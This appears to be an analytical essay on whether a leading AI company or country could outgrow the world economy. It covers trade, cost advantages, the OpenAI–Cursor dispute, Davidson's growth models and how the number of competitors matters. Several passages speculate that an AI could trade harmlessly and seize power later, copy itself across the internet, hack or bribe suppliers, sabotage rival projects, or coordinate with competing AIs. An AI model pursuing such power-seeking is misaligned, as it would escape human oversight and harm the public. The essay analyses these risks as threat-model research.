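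A company with a large data centre would still have reasons to trade. It has a limited number of chips, and an hour they spend on one task can't be spent on another. If an hour of their time earns $1,000 in drug design, the company should not use that hour to write accounting software it could buy for $200, even if its own version would be better. Alignment Forum's *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* objects that AGIs would eventually learn to make everything they now need from people, including computers, and would then trade only with one another. But AGIs might still buy things they could make themselves, because they might have more valuable uses for their time. Trade with people could end if AI labour became so plentiful that people could offer nothing worth the land and energy they used.

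Tomasik, in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, calls Hall's argument one of the more convincing ones against a hard takeoff. He says an AI might not follow Hall's advice to begin by trading, because it might think of a plan for world domination that no person had thought of, though he doubts this, or it might copy itself across the internet. He adds that a good way to spread copies would be to become a product that many people want to install. Such an AI would begin by trading, as Hall recommends, and could seize power later.

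Trade doesn't prevent market power either. Nvidia buys most of what it needs, including the manufacture of its chips, yet Goldstein and Salib say it had a near-monopoly on AI chips until Google's own chips began to challenge it. Hall gives good reasons to expect the leading project to depend on other firms, but it could still charge its customers high prices.

### How much cheaper would the leader be?

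Suppose cognitive labour, the work people do by thinking, makes up 40 percent of an industry's costs, and materials, machines, energy and manual work make up the other 60 percent. If the leader's AI cuts the cost of this cognitive labour by 99 percent, a product that used to cost 100 to make now costs the leader 60 plus 0.4, or 60.4.

In general, if cognitive labour is a fraction *s* of the original cost and AI cuts it by a fraction *r*, the new cost is

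*100 × (1 − s × r)*

The leader's advantage depends on what its rivals can do.

| Cut in cognitive costs from the rival's AI | Rival's cost | How far above the leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 | 32 percent |
| 90 percent | 64 | 6 percent |

If its rival has no AI, the leader can charge just under 100 and make a profit of almost 39.6 on each unit, or charge 80 and drive the rival out of business. But if another firm has an older AI that cuts cognitive costs by 90 percent, that firm will enter the market at any price much above 64, so the leader can make only about 3.6 per unit. The leader's AI is the same in both cases, but its profit per unit is about nine-tenths lower in the second because its competitor has AI too.

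A very large lead in AI can leave the leader with only a small cost advantage, because thinking has become a small part of total costs. The rival's older AI does the same thinking at ten times the leader's cost. Further progress would not help the leader much, because even if its AI did the thinking for free, its total costs would fall only to 60, and the rival's would be about 7 percent higher.

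Six percent might still be enough in some markets, though Hanson doubted that even a 10 percent advantage would usually be worth much.

The leader's cost advantage depends heavily on cognitive labour's share of costs. If that share is 10 percent, the rival with the older AI has costs only 1 percent above the leader's. If it is 90 percent, as it might be in software or legal advice, the leader's cost falls from 100 to 10.9 and the rival's to 19, which is 74 percent higher. The leader would therefore have the best chance of dominating industries where nearly all the cost is cognitive labour.

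The example also assumes both AIs help make the same product. A better AI might invent cheaper materials or a better process. If the leader's AI also cut the other costs by a fifth, and the older AI could not, the leader's cost would be 48.4 and the rival's would be 32 percent higher. A new product could matter even more. If the leader discovers a drug that works and its rival doesn't, comparing their costs is little help in predicting who will get the customers, and patents might protect the leader better than its AI does.

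### Selling access or using the AI

UberTool uses its tools itself and sells almost nothing. A leading AI project could instead sell access to firms in other industries and let them make the products. In the simplest version of the example, the project earns the same whether it sells access or makes the products itself. A firm with costs of 100 and no AI of its own would pay up to 39.6 per unit for access to an AI that saves it that much. If the firm could get the older AI, it would pay only about 3.6 more for the leader's AI than for the older one.

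In practice, selling brings in money sooner, because the customers already have factories and buyers. Suppose an industry makes a million units a year, no rival AI exists, and the leader's customers negotiate to keep half of what they save. The leader earns 19.8 million a year by selling to all of them. If it enters the industry instead, it earns 39.6 million multiplied by its market share, so it needs half the market to earn as much.

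The calculation changes if selling access helps rivals copy the AI. Suppose rivals could build the older AI after one year if the leader sold access, but only after three if it kept the AI secret. By selling access, the leader would earn 19.8 million in the first year. It would earn only 1.8 million in each of the next two, because its customers would save just an extra 3.6 per unit by choosing its AI and would keep half of that. The three-year total would be 23.4 million. The leader would earn more by keeping the AI to itself if its market share averaged more than about 20 percent over the three years. A newcomer might manage this in software, but would be very unlikely to in an industry where it had to build factories.

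Selling could also help the leader improve its AI, if Hanson is right that users supply many of the small insights. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less than it used to. They argue that before about 2024 developers made progress mostly by training on more human-produced data, whereas much of it now comes from reinforcement learning in virtual environments that a company's own engineers build. Customers still show a developer where its model fails on real work, but the developer could learn some of that from its own staff.

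As well as holding back its newest model, a developer can sell to firms in most industries and compete with them in one or two. But customers who expect their supplier to become a competitor will look for a second supplier or build their own model.

### What an AI does not supply

The leader needs physical capital to enter an industry. It can rent some of this, even from a competitor. According to OODA Loop, the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, a total of about $6.3 billion. But either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection could lose this computing power quickly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking warns that large technology companies that control cloud computing or valuable data could refuse rival AI developers access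 to them. Owners of ports, mines or power stations could also refuse an AI company access.

Companies in many industries also need licences. A bank can't take deposits without one, and a drug company can't sell a new drug until it has tested it on patients and waited for the results. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project, by then called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Much of that delay was technical, but even with cars that could drive themselves, Waymo needed permits from two state agencies before it could charge for driverless rides in California, and it has had to expand city by city.

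An established firm has data that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as which machines broke down last winter and which customers paid late. It also has customers who have signed long contracts or trained their staff on its products. Buyers of audits, surgery or aircraft parts want a supplier that has a track record and that they can sue.

A rich company can buy many of these things by buying a firm that has them. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a popular programming tool. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a strong programming agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The price was about 2 percent of SpaceX's market value, which Fortune put at $2.64 trillion at the time. SpaceX could afford Cursor because of its share price, and didn't need to have the best AI. An AI leader with less money would find this harder, and competition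 authorities could stop it from buying one large firm after another.

These obstacles mostly delay the leader, which matters because its followers' AI improves in the meantime. Suppose the leader needs two years to obtain factories and permits, and followers stay six months behind. When the leader sells its first product, its followers will have AI a year and a half more advanced than the leader's was at the start. The leader would keep its cost advantage only if the remaining gap between its AI and theirs still made a difference to the product.

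### The market for AI in 2025 and 2026

Only a few companies build the best models. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. They are replying to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI has the structure of a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but answering one more question is cheap. Users also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more users.

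Goldstein and Salib argue that the high cost of training the best model does not create a natural monopoly, because about six months later other developers can train an equally good one for a fraction of the cost. Several of them let anyone download theirs for free. The measured lag of open-weight models supports this argument. However, the followers keep up partly by distillation, which would be harder if the leader stopped selling its best model. The essay also covers only the market for general-purpose models. It leaves out chips, cloud computing and firms that own several stages of production, where a monopoly might be more likely.

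The leading laboratories are young companies that have grown quickly and now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. They can buy chips that smaller rivals can't afford, which points towards concentration. But $50 billion would be less than a twentieth of 1 percent of a world economy of over $110 trillion, and revenue is not the same as market power. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which is also a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin margins because competition keeps their prices close to their costs.

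Prices are clearer evidence against monopoly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1.25 for the much better GPT-5 in August 2025. The cost of a finished task has fallen less, because newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those too. A monopolist would also cut its prices somewhat if its costs fell, but it would have little reason to pass on so much of the saving while improving the product.

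Customers can often switch models without changing much else. Cursor lets programmers choose between models from several developers, and its owner has promised to keep doing so. Some programmers can switch to a better model the day it appears. This makes it hard for a developer that falls behind to keep its customers, but it also lets one that gets far ahead win customers quickly. Easy switching therefore makes a lasting monopoly less likely only while developers keep overtaking one another.

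However, Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public, and OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-6 Astra. Whatever the reasons, a developer that withholds its strongest model can use it for its own work while rivals and customers use weaker ones, which is the first stage of UberTool's plan. Neither company has gone much further with that plan. Both sell other strong models, and OpenAI has since widened access to Astra.

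The laboratories are also entering their customers' markets. OpenAI sells models to makers of programming tools and competes with them through Codex, which it has extended to creating images, deploying software and managing projects. So far this looks more like an ordinary software company adding features than like UberTool. But programming is almost entirely cognitive labour, so the cost example suggests that an AI developer would begin there.

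### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute over Cursor tested how much power a model developer has over a customer that competes with it. On 28 August 2026, shortly after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

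OpenAI also had a commercial motive, whether or not it acted on it. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. The cutoff would have been incomplete, because programmers could still have connected Cursor to supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. They would have lost the convenience of choosing them from Cursor's menu.

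OpenAI dropped the plan. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds protections covering SpaceX's use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company has published the details, but limits on the use of outputs could help prevent distillation, which is a risk when a customer trains its own models.

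OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a data-centre customer. If the first guess is right, OpenAI needed Cursor's users more than it needed to weaken a competitor. A developer whose model had no close substitute would have been in a stronger position, because many of those users would have had to follow the model to Codex.

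The reversal is evidence against monopoly, but the purchase that led to the dispute suggests the industry may become more concentrated. Cursor had been an independent company that bought models from several developers, and one of them now owns it. SpaceX has also been training a model with Cursor's team. If other developers buy the companies that sell tools built on their models, customers may end up choosing between a few large groups, each with its own models, data centres and products.

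## Whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world

A company that dominated a few industries would still control only a small part of the world economy. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Such a country might then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson called the essay speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

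### Why faster growth could widen a lead

Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If one produces 60 percent of their combined output and both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still produce 60 percent a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI would change this by letting countries turn output into workers. Today a rich country can build more factories, but it can't produce more workers to staff them. If AI and robots did all the thinking and physical work, extra output would buy extra labour, which would produce still more output and better technology, and the growth rate would rise. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used a similar mechanism to explain why world growth sped up over the last 10,000 years. More output fed more people, who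 had more ideas. Later, richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

In his 2025 essay he uses this equation for a country's output after *t* years:

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)*

Here *Y₀* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.001, economies with outputs of 60 and 40 start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

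| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

Two months later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so the formula can hold only until some physical limit slows growth. Until then, the smaller economy stays eight years and four months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars.

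Davidson also gives a simpler example, in which a country has 50 percent more output than its rival. At 3 percent growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If both countries later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99 percent of their combined output. The argument therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years at some point. Davidson finds this plausible, because he thinks the doubling time could fall to weeks near the limits of technology.

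### Trade

The equation treats each country as if it developed alone. But countries that trade can specialise and use one another's inventions, so Davidson thinks the equation should be applied to the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it developed alone while everyone else traded freely, it would be competing with a bloc three times its size, and its share of world output would shrink towards zero.

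Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, or accept only deals that kept it ahead. But a bare majority would not help much in practice. In the equation above, a country that starts with 60 percent of world output reaches 90 percent when its output is doubling about every nine months, while a country that starts with 51 percent reaches 90 percent only when its output is doubling every 25 days.

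A bloc of countries might already account for most of the world's output. Davidson adds up rough shares for the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5), which total 50.5 percent. On these figures, the bloc would lose its majority if any member left, unless countries he omitted, such as South Korea, joined.

He also thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. He multiplies odds, a country's output divided by everyone else's, since multiplying the 25 percent American share by eight would give 200 percent. The American odds are 1 to 3, and eight times that is 8 to 3, or a share of 73 percent. Britain's rise from 1 to 8 percent multiplied its odds by 8.6,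 so a fully consistent calculation gives 74 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with Britain is less convincing. Davidson's British figures run from 1500 to 1900, so they include more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates give Britain about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose only 3.2-fold between those dates, and the same rise would leave the United States with about 52 percent of world output. Britain could also sell to a world economy many times its own size, while a country growing toward 70 percent of world output would have a shrinking foreign market relative to its own economy.

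### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If America suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML and many other foreign suppliers know.

Davidson accepts this but thinks a determined leader could withstand the loss. If an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Making up the loss would take 37 years at 3 percent annual growth, 19 months if output doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader might never have to end trade, because the threat alone could win it a favourable deal. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, so that its output kept rising.

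The losses might not be equal, however. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world lost half, the two would produce the same amount. The leader's position depends on which side needs the other's products more, which can't be determined from total output.

### Diffusion of technology

Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A leader can overcome the problems of trade and self-sufficiency by growing large enough and making a temporary sacrifice, but to prevent copying it would have to restrain its own companies for as long as the race lasted.

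The table shows how copying affects the leader's share of the two economies' combined output, assuming the follower repeats the leader's growth after a delay.

| Follower's delay | Output doubles every two years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 99 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 2 years | 67 percent | 80 percent | over 99.9 percent |
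| 6 months | 54 percent | 59 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 month | 51 percent | 51 percent | 67 percent |

If copying cuts a follower's delay from 14 years to six months, the leader barely has a majority unless output doubles every month. But the follower would need AI nearly as good as the leader's to copy that quickly.

Davidson gives another reason to expect technology to spread. An American company with AGI would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are in other countries. The company could, for instance, make a lot of money by having its AI direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

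In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo compared this to the colonial period, when Europeans built factories, mines and railways on other continents and kept much of the benefit. He also doubted that superintelligent AIs from competing companies would undercut one another, since they might be clever enough to coordinate. Davidson found the comparison chilling but pointed out that Germany could tax production on its own soil. Whether it could enforce the tax would depend on how far the technological gap had already become a military one.

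The American government could ban such deals, but American companies would lose huge revenues and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. A company that sells a robot abroad receives the full price but bears almost none of the resulting loss in America's future share of world output. The government would have to block many sales that made the country richer. Davidson adds that shutting out fellow democracies would offend many Americans.

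The Trump administration, by contrast, wants to establish global dominance through technology exports, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries products to study and use. The council also describes Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. This looks a little like the allied bloc Davidson has in mind, though its members would have to agree on what to withhold from outsiders and trust one another not to sell it.

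Davidson thinks such a bloc is the most likely to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips to China, and they could extend the restrictions to AGI. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try, using obedient AIs to run the government and stop unwanted trade. He is unsure how fast technology would spread after AGI, how difficult it would be to stop, and how hard any country would try.

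### The danger of setting a precedent

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might split afterwards. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He gives four reasons why they might join anyway. People do take such risks, for example when they stage coups. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold the bloc together. Its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't later break. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

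Government power is a weaker safeguard if the government no longer needs most of its citizens. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that rulers have had to answer to their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If machines supplied both the income and the army, a government might side with the people who owned the machines. The country could then outgrow the rest of the world without most of its own people sharing in the growth.

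### Would growth speed up at all?

Most economists don't expect anything like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists that ended in February 2026. Their median forecast was for the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. They also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than humans. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval from 1 to 7 percent.

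Output growing at 7 percent a year takes about ten years to double, five times the maximum doubling time in Davidson's argument. The United States would need about 160 years to reach half of world output if it grew at 3.5 percent a year and everyone else grew at 2.8 percent.

The economists' reasons were that past technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that people will remain a bottleneck in some industries, and that power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. They also noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the working paper on the survey, found that experts disagreed much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

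Binder thinks many economists avoid the question by assuming that AI will never do everything people do. The Council of Economic Advisers openly leaves AGI out of its analysis, but it cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which full automation makes the economy grow by 45 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in just under two years, which is about what Davidson's argument requires. Hanson can accept such growth and still reject a takeover because he expects the growth to be widespread.

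Binder's own estimate starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He treats robots and computer chips as the workforce and asks how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested what it made. In the standard form of this calculation, growth at rate *g* requires

*x = Ax + gBx*

where *x* lists each industry's output, *Ax* is what production uses up, and *gBx* is the new equipment that growth requires. To take an invented case with one industry, suppose each unit of yearly output uses up half a unit and needs three-quarters of a unit of equipment. Then *g* is 0.5/0.75, or 67 percent a year, and output doubles in about a year.

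With the real tables, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Growth would be slower in the early years because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

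Binder's argument is a good answer to the claim that rapid growth needs a constant supply of new ideas, because he assumes no new technology. It is less effective against economists who expect slow permits and political resistance, which he thinks could delay the explosion but not prevent it.

It also doesn't show that a lead would widen. With fixed technology, the doubling time stays the same however large the economy becomes, so two fully automated economies would keep the same relative size. A country that automated two years before an equal rival would remain four times as large. For the gap to keep growing, as Davidson expects, the leader's technology must also keep improving, and followers can copy those improvements.

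### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour but still lack factories and machines.

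He estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, four times its yearly output. Suppose the company has acquired $1 trillion of capital and its monopoly will last another nine months. If its machines can build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, and the company has more capital than the rest of the world by the time its monopoly ends.

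The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about one year just after AGI, and *The industrial explosion* gives the reasoning. At that rate the company would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else built nothing in the meantime. That target may be too high, since much of the world's capital is of little use for making robots. Even if only a tenth of it counts, the company would still need more than five years.

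Robots have multiplied far more slowly than this. According to *The industrial explosion*, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time for robot production at about three years. It also estimates that the supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times present output. If output doubled every month, manufacturers would reach that limit in five months. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, and an AGI might design robots that don't need such gears, but it would still have to get those robots built.

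Davidson later added a note that he now found the company case more plausible. His original analysis started from the point when the company first had AGI. He now thinks the important moment comes after a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without waiting for better hardware. By then the company's AI would be much more capable and would have had longer to experiment with robots. The company would have to overtake its rivals in physical capital before they caught up in AI, which would happen some time after the explosion ended.

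In the discussion that followed, he suggested that the most plausible scenarios involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. From $250 billion, the company would need between ten and eleven doublings to pass $400 trillion, so each would have to take 17 days on average to fit within the six months. He said he would still bet against the company.

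The effect of his correction depends on the size of the software explosion. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. That much extra progress would help, but it is much less clear that it would make factories copy themselves twelve times as fast.

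One advantage the company would have over a country is that its managers could refuse any sale that helped rivals catch up. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene before a private firm acquired an industrial base that it could convert to making weapons.

The leader would also need help from firms like ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get round this by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers and staff to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such firms already keep their most valuable secrets offline and in employees' heads. He noted that ASML's equipment represents years of its suppliers' output and would take many months to replace. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage other AI projects, so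 that ASML had nobody else to wait for.

### Could a small country do it?

Kokotajlo went further than Davidson and claimed that China, or "even maybe Israel", could outgrow the rest of the world. He assumed a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead in the intelligence explosion, and no war or trade embargo. If progress runs 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is equivalent to 50 years of normal progress, longer than the 30-year lead in his 2019 argument.

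In his scenario, Israel's AIs sell software, drugs, films and games to the rest of the world, and the country spends the income on minerals and other materials. It converts its existing factories to make robots, which build better factories. By the time the United States has comparable AI and starts building its first robots, Israel has already built several generations. It produces more than half of the world's output, at least of the kinds most useful for further growth, and can stop trading.

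Israel produces about half a percent of world output. To match everyone else within six months, it would have to double its output nearly eight times, or once every 24 days. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would take more than seven years. Kokotajlo's measure of useful output lowers the target, but probably not enough to make up for such a large gap. He also gave a chance of at least 5 percent but less than 50 percent to a quicker route, in which superintelligent AIs build microscopic self-copying machines within three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent.

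Kokotajlo thought that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly. He kept the six-month lead in his example as an assumption but called the situation unlikely. The lack of an embargo is also a large assumption, because a small country that imported most of its materials would be easy to blockade once others understood what it was doing.

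Davidson asked why Israel as a whole would gain. An Israeli AI company would trade with many more foreign firms than Israeli ones, so unless it merged with the state, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did. Kokotajlo had imagined the company cooperating closely with the government but thought it might succeed without doing so.

Small countries could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world if robots replace workers. Binder expects that a state with few people but an automated industry could outproduce a much more populous one, and he thinks many countries have enough raw materials. Government control over the economy might also matter. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows.

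### Making a lead permanent

Growth on Earth would eventually reach physical limits, and followers could then catch up. Expanding into space might let a country keep its lead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could have a far larger economy. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and keep them after others had matched its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent could take nearly all of these resources by getting there first. Other countries would have good reason to stop it from trying.

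Even a country with nearly all the world's output might be unable to dominate the others. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson had set military questions aside, but agreed this was an oversight. Another reader replied that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable its enemies' missiles. Until then, it would be extraordinarily rich but lack a decisive strategic advantage.

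## How the number of serious competitors changes the outcome

The company in Davidson's calculation has to build its factories before anyone else gets comparable AI. It might have years if its only rival is far behind, but only weeks if four rivals are close. The number of competitors also affects how much customers pay, how long a capability stays secret, and how carefully each developer works. Developers probably take less care when there is more competition.

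### Which firms count

A serious competitor is a project close enough to the leader to limit the leader's prices, market share or power. Thousands of firms sell AI products, so the number of firms is a poor guide to how many serious competitors there are. Better guides are how close a firm's best system is to the leader's, whether the firm can get enough computing power to stay close, and whether it could keep operating if another developer failed or cut it off.

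The faster AI progresses, the closer a competitor must be to the leader to count as serious. A developer six months behind can limit the leader's prices today, because many customers will accept a slightly worse model for less money. In a six-month takeoff, the same developer would begin its own takeoff as the leader finished. The number of serious competitors can therefore fall as progress speeds up, even if no company closes or slows down.

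Companies that depend on one another also add less competition. Suppose ten companies challenge the leader with products adapted from the same open-weight model, whose developer has a 20 percent chance of matching the leader within a year. If the developer fails, all ten companies fail, so the chance that any of them matches the leader is 20 percent, and together they amount to one competitor. If each company built its own model and independently had a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the shared model belonged to the leader, the ten companies would hardly be competitors, because the leader could stop supplying it.

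Developers that share a chip supplier or data centre also count as fewer competitors than their number suggests, as do developers that distil the same model. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude would all lose a source of training data if Anthropic stopped selling access to Claude. They still count as more than one competitor, because they have their own chips and researchers.

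Economists adjust the number of competitors for unequal sizes by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. If one company has half of all computing power and ten others have 5 percent each, the result is 1/(0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), so the eleven companies are as concentrated as about 3.6 equal ones. Even this figure may overstate the number of serious competitors, since each of the ten has only a tenth of the leader's computing power.

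The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. The benchmark scores from May 2026 put four companies within about four months of one another. Both counts could be right, because four companies and several open-weight developers are close enough to hold down prices, but in a takeoff of a few months there might be only two serious competitors, or one.

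### A narrower gap

Suppose each developer's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If there are *n* developers, their abilities cut the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces, which have the same average length. The gap between the best developer and the second best is one of these pieces, so its average length is

*1 / (n + 1)*

The gap is 0.33 for two developers and 0.17 for five. Going from five to ten reduces it by only another 0.08, so the first few competitors matter most.

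The result assumes that abilities have an upper limit, so that adding competitors puts more of them close to it. Without a limit, more competitors may not narrow the gap between the best two. If abilities follow an exponential distribution, in which each additional unit of ability is rarer by the same factor, the average gap is the same for two developers as for a hundred. If a few projects make enormous breakthroughs and most make none, adding competitors can widen the gap, because each is another chance of a breakthrough. How much protection competitors provide therefore depends partly on whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right about how large the undiscovered insights are.

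### Secrets that everyone has to keep

Suppose several developers have the same new capability, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of withholding it from the public. The chance that all of them withhold it is 0.64 for two developers and 0.33 for five. Once one developer releases it, customers can use it, other developers can study it, and those still withholding it have less reason to do so.

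One developer that usually publishes its models matters more than several secretive ones. If four developers each withhold their models with probability 0.8 and a fifth withholds its models with probability 0.1, the chance that all five withhold is only 4 percent.

Adding competitors doesn't make a capability more likely to leak until a second developer has it. While only the leader has it, the chance that it stays private is 0.8, however many followers there are. More competitors can therefore shorten the leader's period of secrecy but not prevent it.

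Developers may also withhold for the same reason, such as a fear that criminals would use a model for hacking. Suppose that half the time a common danger makes all five developers withhold, and otherwise each withholds with probability 0.6. Each still withholds 80 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all five withhold is 54 percent, compared with 33 percent if they decided independently. An agreement to withhold would raise that chance further. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they all withheld them, the public would lose much of the benefit of having several developers.

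### Who gets the gains

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects German factories to keep most of the gains from American AI only if several companies compete to sell it, because a single seller would take most of those gains.

Suppose a factory would earn an extra €100 million a year with the AI, and running the AI costs the seller €10 million. A single seller can charge almost €100 million. Two equally good sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to €10 million, leaving the factory about €90 million. If the second AI adds only €80 million, its owner can offer it for €10 million and leave the factory €70 million. The better seller has to match that, so it can charge up to €30 million. In general, the factory keeps whatever the second-best offer would have given it, and a third seller helps the factory only by improving on that offer or making it harder for the first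 two to fix prices.

If the value of each AI is again a random number between 0 and 1, and running it costs nothing, the buyer keeps on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the gains from the best AI. The table lists this share beside the gap and the chance of secrecy.

| Developers | Average gap between the best two | Chance that all withhold | Buyers' average share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 80 percent | none |
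| 2 | 0.33 | 64 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 0.25 | 51 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 0.17 | 33 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 | 0.09 | 11 percent | 90 percent |

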